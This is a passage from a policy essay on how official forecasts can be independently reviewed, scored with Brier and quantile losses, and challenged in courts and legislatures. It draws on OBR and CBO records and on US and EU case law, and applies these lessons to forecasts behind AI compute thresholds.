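| Euro-country endorsement | National law sets the procedure | Whether the body endorsed the forecast | A government that uses the forecast anyway breaks EU rules |

### Does independence improve forecasts?

Frankel and Jesse Schreger tested this in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013) by comparing euro governments' budget forecasts with the outcomes and checking whether the errors depended on each country's own budget rules and institutions. Governments whose deficits were already above the EU limit of 3% of GDP were especially optimistic about the next few years. This bias was smaller in countries where an independent fiscal institution provided the budget forecasts.

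The result fits the explanation that governments bias their forecasts when a limit binds them, since the independent institution made a difference where the temptation to do so was greatest. But few euro countries had such an institution at the time. The Netherlands has had one since 1945, and a country that has accepted independent forecasts for decades may have more cautious politicians for other reasons. The study also gives more support to having an independent body produce the forecasts than to having it endorse the government's, although the EU regulation of the same year treats the two as equivalent.

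*Independent Fiscal Councils* (2019), a later study by Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues, similarly found that countries with such a council tended to have more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and to comply better with their fiscal rules. This is a correlation too. Governments that already meant to keep to their budgets may have been more willing to set up a council, so the councils may not explain the difference.

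In Chile, independent panels estimate the economy's underlying growth and the long-run price of copper, on which much of the government's income depends. Officials discard the highest and lowest copper estimates, average the rest, and use the panels' figures in their own budget calculations. Frankel credits this arrangement with keeping Chile's official forecasts from becoming too optimistic, even in booms. An AI regulator could similarly ask a panel to estimate the yearly growth in training compute and in efficiency, then do the arithmetic itself. A panel costs much less than a forecasting office and covers the assumptions that matter most.

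Independent review doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. The OBR expected for years that British productivity growth would recover, and it mostly didn't. Independence removes a motive to bias the forecast but adds no knowledge, so an independent body will usually share its profession's mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert underestimated AI progress despite having no threshold to defend. An official forecaster and a reviewer may also both rely on Epoch AI's database, so the reviewer would do more good by checking the forecast against other evidence, such as developers' reports to the Commission.

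Independent bodies also depend on the governments they check. The Treasury funds the OBR. Departments send the OBR results from their models, but the OBR doesn't routinely see the models themselves, according to the National Audit Office. It questions departments about past performance and changes in method, and can alter any forecast it thinks is wrong. A government may also leave the forecaster out, as Britain's did in September 2022, when it announced large tax cuts without publishing an OBR forecast. Parliament passed a law in 2024 requiring an OBR assessment of very large measures.

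A body that holds confidential information can also leak it. In November 2025 the OBR's forecast appeared online before the Chancellor's budget speech, and the OBR's chair resigned within days. A similar mistake with developers' planned training runs would give their competitors information that could not be taken back.

### Who could check an AI forecast?

The conditions in the EU regulation are a useful test for bodies that might check AI forecasts. Such a body needs a legal basis, freedom from instructions, the right to speak publicly, competent members, money and information. It should also be independent of the AI companies. No existing body meets every condition.

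The EU's scientific panel would make a good peer reviewer of the forecasts behind compute thresholds. Under the AI Act, its members must be independent of AI developers and can advise the AI Office on which models pose systemic risk. The panel could review a forecast behind a new threshold within weeks if the Commission asked. But the Commission chooses the members, who have other jobs, and doesn't have to consult them before it changes the threshold. To endorse forecasts, as Italy's budget office does, the panel would need its own staff and a right to publish its opinion without being asked.

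National AI institutes have stronger technical staff. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, so it can judge whether a trend in test scores reflects real ability. But it belongs to a government department, and it relies on developers' cooperation for much of its access, so it might hesitate to publish a forecast they disliked. Britain has no compute threshold, so the institute could review the Commission's or California's forecast without judging its own government's rule, though Britain competes with the EU and California for AI companies.

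The American testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, as does the Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the AI export thresholds of 2025. Under OMB's stricter rules, a scientist from the centre could review the bureau's forecast only in rare cases. The scientist would need essential expertise that the bureau couldn't find elsewhere, could not hold a management or policy post, and would need written approval from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. The rule makes sense because both offices answer to the same Secretary.

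National academies have the best review procedures. OMB told agencies to adopt or adapt the American academy's policy on conflicts of interest, and it presumes that the main findings of the academy's official reports need no further review. An agency can also commission the academy to review a draft. But academy studies are often slow. If one took 18 months, the largest training run would grow more than ninefold in that time at the rate Kumar and Manning cite. A standing committee that reviewed each year's forecast would not have to start over. The American academy also depends heavily on federal contracts, which gives an administration some influence over it.

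Statistical offices know how to collect companies' figures, keep them confidential and publish totals on a fixed date. Some also make projections, for example of population. They have few people who understand how developers train models, so they are poorly placed to judge an estimate of algorithmic efficiency. But they could take over the count of models above each threshold, which is now hard to settle because estimates differ widely. Reviewers from other bodies could then compare the forecast with a count that neither the forecaster nor a developer had produced.

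Private researchers now do the most detailed forecasting. OMB's rules would bar them from reviewing work they helped produce, which could exclude Epoch AI's staff from reviewing a forecast built on its data and methods. Epoch AI also has a financial tie to a developer, because OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems. Under the American rules, an agency would have to examine such a tie but could still decide that it needed the expertise. Kumar and Manning could review an official forecast that didn't copy their method.

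AI companies know the most about their own plans. Excluding their engineers altogether would reduce conflicts of interest, but the remaining reviewers might not know that training methods had changed. The American academy's procedures and Chile's panels suggest a compromise, in which engineers answer the reviewers' questions in writing and people without a stake evaluate the answers. The reviewers should ask several companies the same question, including some that would lose from a higher threshold.

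## How can a forecast be scored afterwards, and what should follow from a bad score?

Reviewers can question a method before officials use it, but nobody can measure the forecast's accuracy until its date arrives. Even then, officials may be unable to check it because someone has overwritten the old edition, worded the question loosely or never said whose figures would decide the outcome. Britain's OBR and America's CBO have scored their own budget forecasts for years, and their records show that scoring can improve a method, though it can take a very long time.

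### Settling the terms in advance

An agency has to keep each dated edition of a forecast, called a vintage, exactly as it published it. Suppose an agency forecasts in June 2027 that 60 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and officials set a threshold on that basis. A year later the agency raises its forecast to 90, and the true count turns out to be 92. If the agency keeps only the later edition, its record looks excellent, even though officials acted on a number about a third too low.

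The agency should also say beforehand which editions of its forecast it will score, because an agency that chooses afterwards could leave out its worst one. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares the 2024–25 financial year with forecasts from one, two and five years earlier. For the five-year comparison, the office replaced its official forecast of March 2020 with a scenario from July 2020. It had a good reason, since it had finished the March forecast before the effects of the pandemic were clear, and it published the March figures in a supplement.

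The disclosure list already includes a precise question, a deadline and a named source for the count. Without them, nobody can score a forecast, because a question like "How many large models will there be?" has no single answer.

Sources can disagree even about the past. For the year to the second quarter of 2025, provisional official figures showed British output per hour falling by 0.8%, according to the think tank IPPR. The Resolution Foundation, another think tank, relied heavily on tax data to count workers and estimated growth of 1.6%. Official sources also revise their own figures. In cash terms, the OBR forecast the government's 2024–25 receipts to within about £0.4 billion of £1,139 billion. Its forecast of receipts as a share of the economy was 2.1 percentage points too high, largely because statisticians had since raised their estimate of the economy's size.

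The office handles data revisions by naming the exact releases it scores against, one from February 2026 and one from April. An AI agency would need to do the same, since Epoch AI keeps adding old models to its database. In its forecast, the agency could name the count published on a certain day as the official answer, then report any later revision beside it.

### Scoring a probability

Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an agency gives many different events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should occur. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Suppose a new largest training run appears in 30% of quarters. One forecaster says 30% every quarter. Another says 90% in 25% of quarters and 10% in the rest, and both probabilities prove accurate. Both forecasters are calibrated, but only the second can tell a regulator when to expect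 a new run.

The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards the second forecaster. For N yes-or-no events, with p the stated probability and o equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, it is

Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (p − o)².

A perfect score is zero, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. In the example, the forecaster who always says 30% can expect a score of 0.21, and the other can expect 0.09.

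Suppose an agency gives four events probabilities of 90%, 70%, 60% and 20%, and only the first two happen. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.125.

The score also encourages honest forecasts. If an official believes the probability is p but reports q, her expected score on that event is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). She can't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when she reports what she believes. But the incentive is weak. An official who believes 60% and reports 90% adds only 0.09 to her expected score, which she may accept if her minister wants a high number.

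### Scoring a range

Most compute forecasts are ranges, so they need a different score. The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, takes each percentile in turn. If q is the forecast for the percentile τ (written as a fraction, so 0.95 for the 95th) and y is the outcome, the loss is

τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above the forecast, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below.

At the 95th percentile, an outcome one unit above the forecast is penalized 19 times as heavily as one that is one unit below it, which is right because the outcome should rarely exceed that percentile. The regulator who considered missing a dangerous model four times as bad as covering a harmless one had a loss of the same shape, with τ at 0.8.

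Kumar and Manning's forecast has a median of 165 models and a 90% range of 103 to 306, whose ends can be treated as the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the count at the end of 2028 is 200, the losses at the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile are 0.05 × 97, 0.5 × 35 and 0.05 × 106, which total about 28. The table compares this forecast with a vaguer one that has the same median but a range of 50 to 1,000.

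| Actual count | Loss for 103 to 306 | Loss for 50 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 28 | 65 |
| 400 | 222 | 165 |

Checking only whether the outcome fell inside the range favors the vaguer forecast, because its range contains both counts. The quantile loss penalizes the wider range when the narrower one would also have contained the outcome, and rewards it when the narrower one misses. For quantities that multiply each year, such as the size of the largest training run, the agency should take logarithms before scoring. Otherwise the last and largest year will dominate the score.

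### How little a short record proves

Suppose an agency publishes one 90% range a year. If the ranges are well calibrated, the chance that six or fewer of ten outcomes fall inside them is about 1.3%, so that result would be strong evidence of overconfidence. But the test takes ten years and misses many overconfident forecasters. If the ranges contain the outcome only 60% of the time, there is still about a 38% chance that seven or more of the ten outcomes fall inside them.

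Three years of results give very little evidence of whether 90% ranges are accurate. Ranges that hold only 60% of the time will still be right three years in a row about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), compared with 73% for ranges that do hold 90% of the time. A reader who thought the two equally likely at the start should, after three hits, put the chance that the ranges hold 90% of the time at only about 77%.

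An agency could build a record faster by forecasting every quarter or forecasting more things, but both help less than they appear to because the errors are related. The 2022 rise in energy prices threw off the OBR's forecasts of inflation, wages, interest rates and borrowing together, so the four misses were closer to one independent miss. Five-year forecasts made in successive years also share four of their five years, so ten annual editions contain only about two separate tests. Accuracy at three months is weak evidence of accuracy at three years.

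### The OBR's yearly reports

British law requires the office to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. In March 2024 it had forecast borrowing of £87 billion for 2024–25, and the government borrowed £152 billion. Its evaluators look for four causes of such a gap:

- policies that the government announced after the forecast;
- an economy that behaved differently from the forecast;
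- items that statisticians moved into or out of the public sector;
- everything else, including faults in the models.

Nearly all of the £65 billion gap came from higher spending. Inflation and interest rates stayed higher than expected, which raised the cost of benefits and debt, and the government increased departmental budgets in its autumn 2024 Budget. The errors on inflation and interest rates are a forecasting problem, but the office was not supposed to predict the budget increase, since its forecasts assume that stated policy continues.

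Sorting errors this way also shows which forecasts were accurate by luck. The July 2020 scenario put borrowing at £116 billion, which was much closer. Spending was £216 billion higher than in the scenario and receipts were £180 billion higher, so the two errors mostly cancelled. Kumar and Manning's count could also prove right by luck, if compute grew faster than they assumed while developers used a smaller share of it for training. An agency should therefore score the assumptions as well as the total.

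The office also compares its forecasts with those of outside forecasters. Two years ahead, it expected inflation of 0.9% in 2024, while the median outside forecast was 2.4%. Actual inflation was 2.5%. The office says that energy prices were very volatile in early 2023, so forecasters who used market prices from different moments could have reached quite different numbers. That may explain much of the gap, but nobody can confirm it because outside forecasters rarely publish their energy assumptions.

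Scoring did improve part of the OBR's method. In March 2022 the OBR assumed that the knock-on effects of higher energy prices, such as higher wages, would add 25% to their direct effect on inflation. By 2023 its own evaluation put the figure closer to 50%, and it raised the assumption and rewrote its wage equations.

### Sixteen years of productivity forecasts

Scoring took much longer to correct the OBR's forecasts of productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work. Productivity largely determines how much tax a government can expect to collect. It grew by 2.1% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis, and from 2010 the OBR kept expecting growth to recover much of the way to that rate. But growth averaged 0.6% a year in the 2010s and 0.4% from 2020 to 2024.

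After the government's 2016 Autumn Statement, the British magazine Prospect complained that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) was once again predicting a gradual recovery in productivity growth. The OBR's yearly evaluation signalled a change in 2017, as Public Finance's *OBR budget revises down productivity growth forecast for UK* recounts, and that November the OBR cut its medium-term assumption for productivity growth by half a percentage point. It later admitted that its forecasts had still been too optimistic. By March 2025, according to the OBR, the assumption had fallen from about 2.2% to 1¼% in ten years.

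The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), published that November, then lowered the assumption from 1.3% to 1.0%. On its own, the cut could have reduced tax revenue in 2029–30 by about £16 billion. It was one of at least six downgrades of similar or larger size.

The mistake was understandable, because productivity had usually bounced back after earlier shocks, and early data after the pandemic seemed to show it rising towards the office's assumption. Later editions of the same data showed that it wasn't. IPPR made a similar point against the 2025 cut, arguing that the latest weak figures were provisional and likely to change, so they were no immediate reason for a cut. City AM's *OBR hands Rachel Reeves first damning pre-Budget report on UK economy* reports that Chris Curtis, a Labour MP, objected to the timing. The Resolution Foundation supported a downgrade even though it thought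 recent productivity growth had been strong.

I find the Resolution Foundation's position the most convincing, because a decade and a half of errors in one direction are stronger evidence than one good or bad year of uncertain data. The 1.0% assumption is still above the average since 2010. The OBR calculates that if growth were 0.5% a year, the government's planned surplus on its day-to-day budget in 2029–30 would become a £6 billion deficit.

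### The CBO's error tables

CBO also publishes its latest errors alongside its average past errors. CBO (2026) reports that its June 2024 projection put the 2025 deficit too high by 0.7% of national income, compared with an average past error of 1.1%. It underestimated revenue by 6%, the same as its average error. These averages ignore direction, so they don't show whether an agency tends to forecast too high or too low. An agency that was 4% too high one year and 4% too low the next would have the same average as one that was 4% too high in both. Agencies should also publish an average in which overestimates and underestimates offset each other.

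Part of the 2025 error came from President Trump's tariffs. Customs duties raised $195 billion, against the $76 billion that CBO had projected in January 2025. CBO has long counted such unusual changes in administration policy as its own errors, because they are hard to separate from other effects. It also published its results without customs duties, and the deficit error then fell to 0.3% of national income. Publishing both figures avoids having to choose between a score that makes the forecaster look worse than it deserves and one that invites excuses, since a forecaster can usually find a policy change to blame.

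No AI forecaster has a record like CBO's longer one, which covers economic forecasts from as early as 1976 and compares them with the administration's and with two surveys of private forecasters (CBO 2025).

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Tariff policy changed for reasons unrelated to CBO's forecast. A forecast that triggers a policy is harder to score, because the forecast itself causes the policy change. Suppose a law imposes new requirements on models above 10^26 FLOP whenever an agency forecasts more than 50 of them for the following year. There would be 55 without the requirements, but in response developers of 11 models would train slightly smaller ones to stay under the threshold, leaving 44.

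If the agency forecasts more than 50, the duties apply and the count is 44. If it forecasts 50 or fewer, the duties don't apply and the count is 55. The agency therefore can't publish a single number that comes true. Either way, a critic can say that the forecast was wrong and that the agency made the wrong decision about the duties.

The remedy is to publish two forecasts, one without the rule and one with it. The agency would announce 55 and 44, and the law would specify that the trigger depends on the first. Budget forecasters already work in a similar way. CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the likely outcomes under current law, and CBO (2025) explains that this includes changes already scheduled in law, such as a tax deduction limit that falls from $40,000 to $10,000 after 2029. The OBR forecasts the public finances before and after each Budget's new policies. In November 2025, its forecast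 without them showed the government meeting its main target with only £4 billion to spare. Ministers raised taxes, among other measures, and the margin became £22 billion. The £4 billion forecast can never be checked against an outcome, because the policies it assumed were changed.

Once the duties apply, the agency can score only the forecast of 44, because the forecast of 55 assumed no duties. If the 44 turns out wrong, the agency may not be able to tell whether it misjudged what would have happened without the duties or how much difference they would make. The OBR had this problem when it forecast growth of 2% for 2025, including a boost from the government's October 2024 Budget, and the economy grew by 1.4%. The OBR said it couldn't be definitive about whether growth without the Budget was weaker than it had thought or the Budget did less, because it had no counterfactual to compare.

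A regulator with good data could do a little better by looking for models that bunch just under the line, as economists do with incomes just under a tax threshold. If the usual spread of model sizes would put 20 models between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and developers report 30, they probably shrank about ten to stay under the line. Adding those ten to the 44 above the line gives 54, close to the forecast of 55. The method fails if developers avoid the line in other ways, such as cancelling a model or training one through distillation. The agency can also forecast something the rule hardly affects, such as total sales of AI chips, and use its accuracy there as a partial check.

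### What should follow from a bad score

British law requires only an explanation for a missed forecast. A Treasury minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the OBR must explain why its forecasts and the outcomes differ, according to Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). An explanation takes little effort, so an agency can be required to give one after every miss, including those caused by bad luck. But it may not change anything. After its Itanium forecast failed, the US Commerce Department gave an explanation and kept the export limit.

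A mandatory outside review of the method is more demanding, and an agency shouldn't face one every time it has bad luck. The table shows how often an agency would fail different tests if its 90% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time, and if they contained it only 60% of the time. It assumes one forecast a year and errors that are unrelated from year to year.

| Test that forces a review | Honest agency fails | Overconfident agency fails |
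|---|---|---|
| Any miss in the first year | 10% | 40% |
| Two or more misses in the first three years | 3% | 35% |
| Four or more misses in ten years | 1% | 62% |
| Two misses within any three years in a row, over ten years | 13% | 84% |

The last test looks best for AI. It can trigger a review as early as the second year and catches most overconfident agencies within a decade, but it has roughly a one-in-eight chance of sending a sound method to review. That risk is acceptable if the review takes a few weeks, but it would be too high if failing the test cancelled a law.

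An agency can also use a bad record to set the width of its next range, as the OBR does in its fan charts. The OBR's forecasts of borrowing four years ahead have missed by a median of £54 billion, so it gave the government only a 59% chance of meeting its main target, even with a £22 billion margin. An AI agency with five results can't calculate a percentile that way, but it can make a rougher correction. If its range ran from half the median to twice the median, and two of the five outcomes were three times the median, the next range should reach at least three times the median. The agency may welcome a wider range because outcomes rarely fall outside it. This is a further reason to use the quantile loss, which also penalises width, and not just count misses.

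Punishing the forecasters themselves would probably backfire. A forecaster who fears for her job has reason to stay close to other forecasts, since a mistake that others shared is easier to defend. Staying close to outside forecasts would have helped the OBR on inflation but not on borrowing, where outside forecasts for 2024–25 were also far too low at every horizon.

The strongest consequence of a bad score is that the decision based on the forecast expires. Suppose a regulator raises a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because it forecasts 150 models above the lower line and has staff for 50. If only 40 models turn out to be above that line, the reason for the higher threshold is gone, even if an unforeseeable chip shortage caused the error. So expiry should depend on the size of the error, and a review of the method should depend on whether the forecaster could have done better. These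 tests often give different results, as in 2020, when the pandemic caused large errors that forecasters could not reasonably have avoided.

Expiry would bring back the old threshold, which may suit the present even less than the new one. Companies that planned around the higher threshold would suddenly owe duties on models already in training. A company that would gain from expiry could also help cause it by delaying a release until after the counting date. A milder rule would keep the new threshold in force for six months after a large forecasting error, then let it lapse unless the regulator had readopted it with a new forecast and new reasons.

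## What can courts and legislatures do about a flawed forecast?

No AI law yet makes a threshold lapse when the forecast behind it turns out badly wrong, so a company or campaign group that objects to a forecast has to persuade a court or a legislature to act. American judges have thrown out official forecasts and models because an agency pursued the wrong goal or hid its method, but they rarely do so just because the number was wrong.

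### A biofuel forecast with a purpose

In 2007 Congress tried to create a market for cellulosic biofuel, a motor fuel made from grasses, wood and farm waste. It required refiners and importers to buy a fixed amount each year, although nobody was yet making the fuel commercially. The law also required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to project the next year's production every November and, if the projection was below the quota, to lower the quota to match. The forecast therefore set the size of a legal duty, which is close to a forecast-based trigger.

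EPA had to base its projection on an estimate from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. Most of the figures in the table come from *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to national rules. The 2012 production figure is from NCC Washington Report's *Following Court Ruling, EPA Drops 2012 Cellulosic Biofuel Requirement* (2013).

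| Year | Quota set in 2007 | EIA projection | EPA projection | Actual production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 million gallons | 5.0 million | 5.0 million | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 million gallons | 3.9 million | 6.6 million | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 million gallons | 6.9 million | 8.65 million | 20,069 |

For 2012, EIA assumed that a new commercial plant would run at a quarter of its capacity in its first year, while EPA relied on the start-up dates the owners gave. Refiners that could not buy enough fuel risked a penalty, and the American Petroleum Institute (API), which represents oil companies, sued. EPA's *Brief for Respondent* (2012) argued that Congress knew the industry needed a guaranteed market to develop. It said EPA had reasonably counted the capacity likely to open during the year, whereas API wanted it to count only past production.

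The judges accepted much of this. They held that EPA could depart from EIA's estimate if it gave that estimate great respect, and that it could use the producers' own figures, since EIA had used them too. But EPA had written in the rule that it was balancing uncertainty against the goal of promoting growth in the industry. The court held that EPA had to take "neutral aim at accuracy" and struck down the projection.

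The court read "projected" to mean a prediction of what would actually happen. The safety valve protected refiners from having to buy fuel that nobody had made, so a forecast that deliberately risked overestimating production would defeat its purpose. EPA also couldn't defend the forecast as pressure to innovate. Regulators sometimes set engine makers a pollution limit that only new technology can meet, but here the refiners faced the penalty while other companies had the plants and expertise. The judges summed up EPA's message as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers."

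A footnote in the ruling defines the tilt more exactly, using the sum of the sizes of all possible overestimates, each weighted by its probability, and the same sum for underestimates. A method is tilted if its designers plan for the first sum to be larger. The first sum minus the second equals the forecast minus the mean of the possible outcomes, so the sums are equal only when the forecast is the mean.

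The regulator's forecast of the fall in compute needs had a median of about fourfold and a mean of about 4.6, but she published 6.3 because she feared missing a dangerous model. That forecast would be unlawful under a law like the one that governed EPA's quota. Publishing the safety margin separately wouldn't help, because EPA had to set the quota at the projection itself, so legislators who want to allow a margin have to provide for it in the law.

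An inaccurate forecast can also give critics a new chance to sue. A company normally has 60 days to challenge a rule of this kind, and the biofuel industry argued that API should have sued a year earlier, when EPA first used its forecasting method. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because a method can look more arbitrary the longer an agency keeps using it. EPA had just forecast 6.6 million gallons for a year in which companies made none, and it had to take that failure into account.

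### When a wrong forecast is still lawful

The ruling came on 25 January 2013, after the 2012 compliance year had ended. EPA dropped the 2012 requirement and refunded companies that had paid instead of buying fuel. Six days after the ruling, it proposed a 2013 target of 14 million gallons, which it later cut to 6 million. Soon after EPA signed the final rule, one of the two expected producers announced that it would make much less than it had told the agency. EPA agreed to reconsider, and by then it could use the actual production figure of 810,185 gallons (EPA 2015). Two members of Congress had introduced a bill to base the targets on actual output, but it did not become law.

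Endres and Endres (2013), in *Successful Legal Challenge to Renewable Fuel Standard Likely to Have Minimal Long-Term*, correctly predicted that EPA could still depart substantially from EIA's estimates as long as its method had no explicit bias. For 2016, EPA sorted producers into four groups by fuel type and experience and estimated a range of output for each group. It chose a point a quarter, half or three quarters of the way up each range, with lower points for less proven producers. In a challenge to that forecast, the D.C. Circuit (2017) held that the neutrality rule forbids only deliberate bias. Anyone challenging the method on other grounds has to show that the agency acted unreasonably, which is harder.

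An AI regulator could copy EPA's method. Suppose companies that have already trained models above 10^26 FLOP say they will release 30 to 50 more, and newcomers say 0 to 20. The regulator could pick the point three-quarters of the way up the first range, which is 45, and one-quarter of the way up the second, which is 5, for a forecast of 50 models. EPA had to explain in the rule itself why it chose those points, but it didn't have to prove they were the best.

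The D.C. Circuit (2019) later rejected a claim that the new method always overestimated. The method had forecast 34% too little fuel for the end of 2015 and about 16% too much for 2016 (partly on estimated data), and the judges saw no pattern in those errors. They were even more lenient about imports of sugarcane ethanol. EPA had forecast 200 million gallons for 2017, although imports were 64 million in 2014 and 89 million in 2015, and EPA expected 76 million in 2016. The court saw "some force" in the objection to this forecast but upheld it because judges are especially deferential to predictions.

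The Supreme Court set a deferential tone in 1983, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v Natural Resources Defense Council*. When assessing the environmental effects of new reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation. The justices upheld the assumption without dissent, noting that the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, had overestimated other releases, and was using the figure for a limited purpose. They wrote that a court reviewing predictions at the frontiers of science, as opposed to simple findings of fact, must generally be "at its most deferential". On that view, a judge would examine an agency's count of existing AI models more strictly than its forecast of future ones.

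Judges defer less to an agency on what a law means than on the forecast itself. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges alone now decide whether the word "projected" allows a biased forecast, though the agency still has latitude on the estimate. Hargrove (2013), in *D.C. Circuit Reviews EPA’s 2012 Renewable Fuel Standard Rule*, thought that the API court deferred less than it claimed to. A legislature that wants a neutral AI forecast should therefore put the word "projected" or "expected" in the statute. The EU AI Act only requires the Commission to keep its threshold in line with the state of the art, and a court would struggle to read that as a neutrality rule.

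### The duty to show the method in time

American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. Since the 1970s the D.C. Circuit has held that they must also publish the technical studies behind the proposal, early enough for people to criticise them.

In 2003 the federal agency that regulates truck safety raised the daily limit on driving time from 10 hours to 11. A court struck the rule down the next year because the agency had ignored drivers' health. Congress kept the rule in force for up to a year anyway, and in 2005 the agency adopted it again almost unchanged, with a new model of how crash risk rises during a shift.

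The agency had commissioned a study of fatal truck crashes. The driver was fatigued in 4.4% of crashes in the tenth hour of driving, 9.6% in the eleventh, and 25% in the thirteenth hour and beyond. The agency drew a smooth curve through the data but plotted the last figure at hour 17 instead of hour 13, which pulled the curve down at hour 11. It then divided each hour's risk by an average that included the eleventh hour. In the finished model, the eleventh hour was only 30% riskier than the tenth, although the risk had more than doubled in the crash data.

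The agency did not disclose these steps until it published the final rule, after the comment period. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007), the D.C. Circuit struck down the longer limit for that reason and because the agency had never explained the method. After the hearing, a government lawyer wrote that 17 hours was the average driving time in crashes after the twelfth hour. The judges would not accept a reason that a lawyer supplied after the fact, even if it was a good one.

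An objector also has to show that the secrecy mattered by saying what it would have argued had it seen the method. Public Citizen, the consumer group that won the trucking case, did this by redrawing the curve with the last point at hour 13. A critic of an AI forecast would need the data and enough expertise to do the same.

The Federal Communications Commission blacked out parts of its studies on radio interference from internet services that run over power lines when it published them. Amateur radio operators sued, and in *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), the D.C. Circuit ordered the agency to release the full studies and accept comments on them. The court also found that the agency had not properly explained its assumption about how fast interference fades with distance. According to ARRL, the operators' association, one blacked-out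 passage reported "virtually no decay" in emissions 230 metres from the equipment.

Winning these cases changed the official numbers very little. AJOT's *Court of Appeals Voids Portions of HOS Rules* reported that the limit for truckers would return to 10 hours, but the agency restored the 11-hour limit by interim rule that December, and it still applies. The D.C. Circuit (2013) described the 2007 decision as resting on two technical shortcomings. The communications agency also kept its usual assumption about interference, though it let operators measure the effect at each site. Publishing a method lets critics find mistakes, but an agency can often correct its explanation and reach the same answer.

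The disclosure duty is also vulnerable. In *American Radio Relay League, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit and now on the Supreme Court, agreed with the result only because earlier decisions bound him. He wrote separately that the disclosure rule did not fit the text of the statute. If a majority of the Supreme Court came to agree, agencies might only have to describe a proposal, without disclosing the studies behind it.

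The duty doesn't cover every AI threshold either. The 2018 export control law exempts the Commerce Department's export rules from the usual comment procedure and from ordinary court review. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was one of these rules, so a chip maker could not have demanded the forecast behind the rule's 10^26 threshold the way Public Citizen demanded the trucking model.

Courts have mostly held that the Information Quality Act gives nobody a legal right to information or to its correctness. In *Salt Institute v Leavitt* (2006), salt producers and the US Chamber of Commerce disputed government statements that eating less salt lowers blood pressure, and asked for the trial data behind them. A federal appeals court dismissed the case on that ground. A developer that disputes an agency's estimate of efficiency gains can ask for a correction under the Act, but it should also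 object during the comment period for any rule that uses the estimate, because a court can enforce the agency's duties in rulemaking.

### English and European judges

English judges also require officials to explain the analysis behind a decision, and they ruled against NICE when it refused to give Eisai a working spreadsheet. In *R (Law Society) v Lord Chancellor* (2018) they went further and examined the analysis itself. The justice minister had cut criminal defence solicitors' fees in cases with heavy paperwork to offset a rise in spending of more than £30 million a year. His department attributed the rise to a ruling about which pages counted towards fees. It did not publish its calculation during the consultation, and the Law Society got it only through the court case.

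The High Court held that the consultation was unfair and that the calculation was too flawed for any reasonable minister to rely on. A decision can be irrational, the judges wrote, if the reasoning contains "a serious logical or methodological error". This test is hard to meet, and it helped that the department was estimating past spending from its own records, so the judges did not have to second-guess a prediction. Any British minister who set a compute threshold after a consultation would have to meet the same standards.

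EU judges overturn a complex technical assessment only for a "manifest error", but they do check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. The Court of Justice applied this test to a prediction in 2005, in *Commission v Tetra Laval*. The European Commission had blocked the takeover of a maker of bottling machines because it expected the buyer, which dominated the market for drinks cartons, to use that strength against rivals. The court accepted that the Commission had to predict behaviour, but said it must do so with great care. The evidence didn't support the prediction, so the ban was annulled.

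A court can annul a delegated act in the same way. In 2020 the Commission classified some forms of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. Its scientific advisers relied on a rat study and calculated how much of the rats' lungs the powder had filled. They used the density of a single particle, although the particles clump together and take up more space. The EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in August 2025. The classification stayed in force until then, because annulment of a regulation takes effect only when any appeal has failed.

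The companies won, but only five and a half years after the Commission published the act. If the largest training run grew 4.5-fold a year, it would become several thousand times bigger over that time.

Parliament and the Council can act much faster than courts, and they don't have to prove an error. In 2016 the Commission adopted a delegated act on the information sheets that investment firms give to ordinary savers. The sheets had to show how an investment might perform in good and bad conditions. Members of Parliament objected that the method for these scenarios was flawed, and that for some products even the bad scenario would show no loss. Parliament rejected the act by 602 votes to 4, a rare legislative veto of a forecasting method, and the Commission had to revise it.

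It is also encouraging, though the revised method later gave overly optimistic results after several good years in the markets, and the EU had to change it again. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 votes, to object, so absences help the Commission. Parliament or the Council can also, at any time, revoke the Commission's power to change the AI threshold, but that would leave the old number in place.

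### The Medicare payment board

The United States has also tried a true forecast-based trigger. The 2010 health reform law created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to limit spending on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The board's role went beyond giving advice, despite its name.

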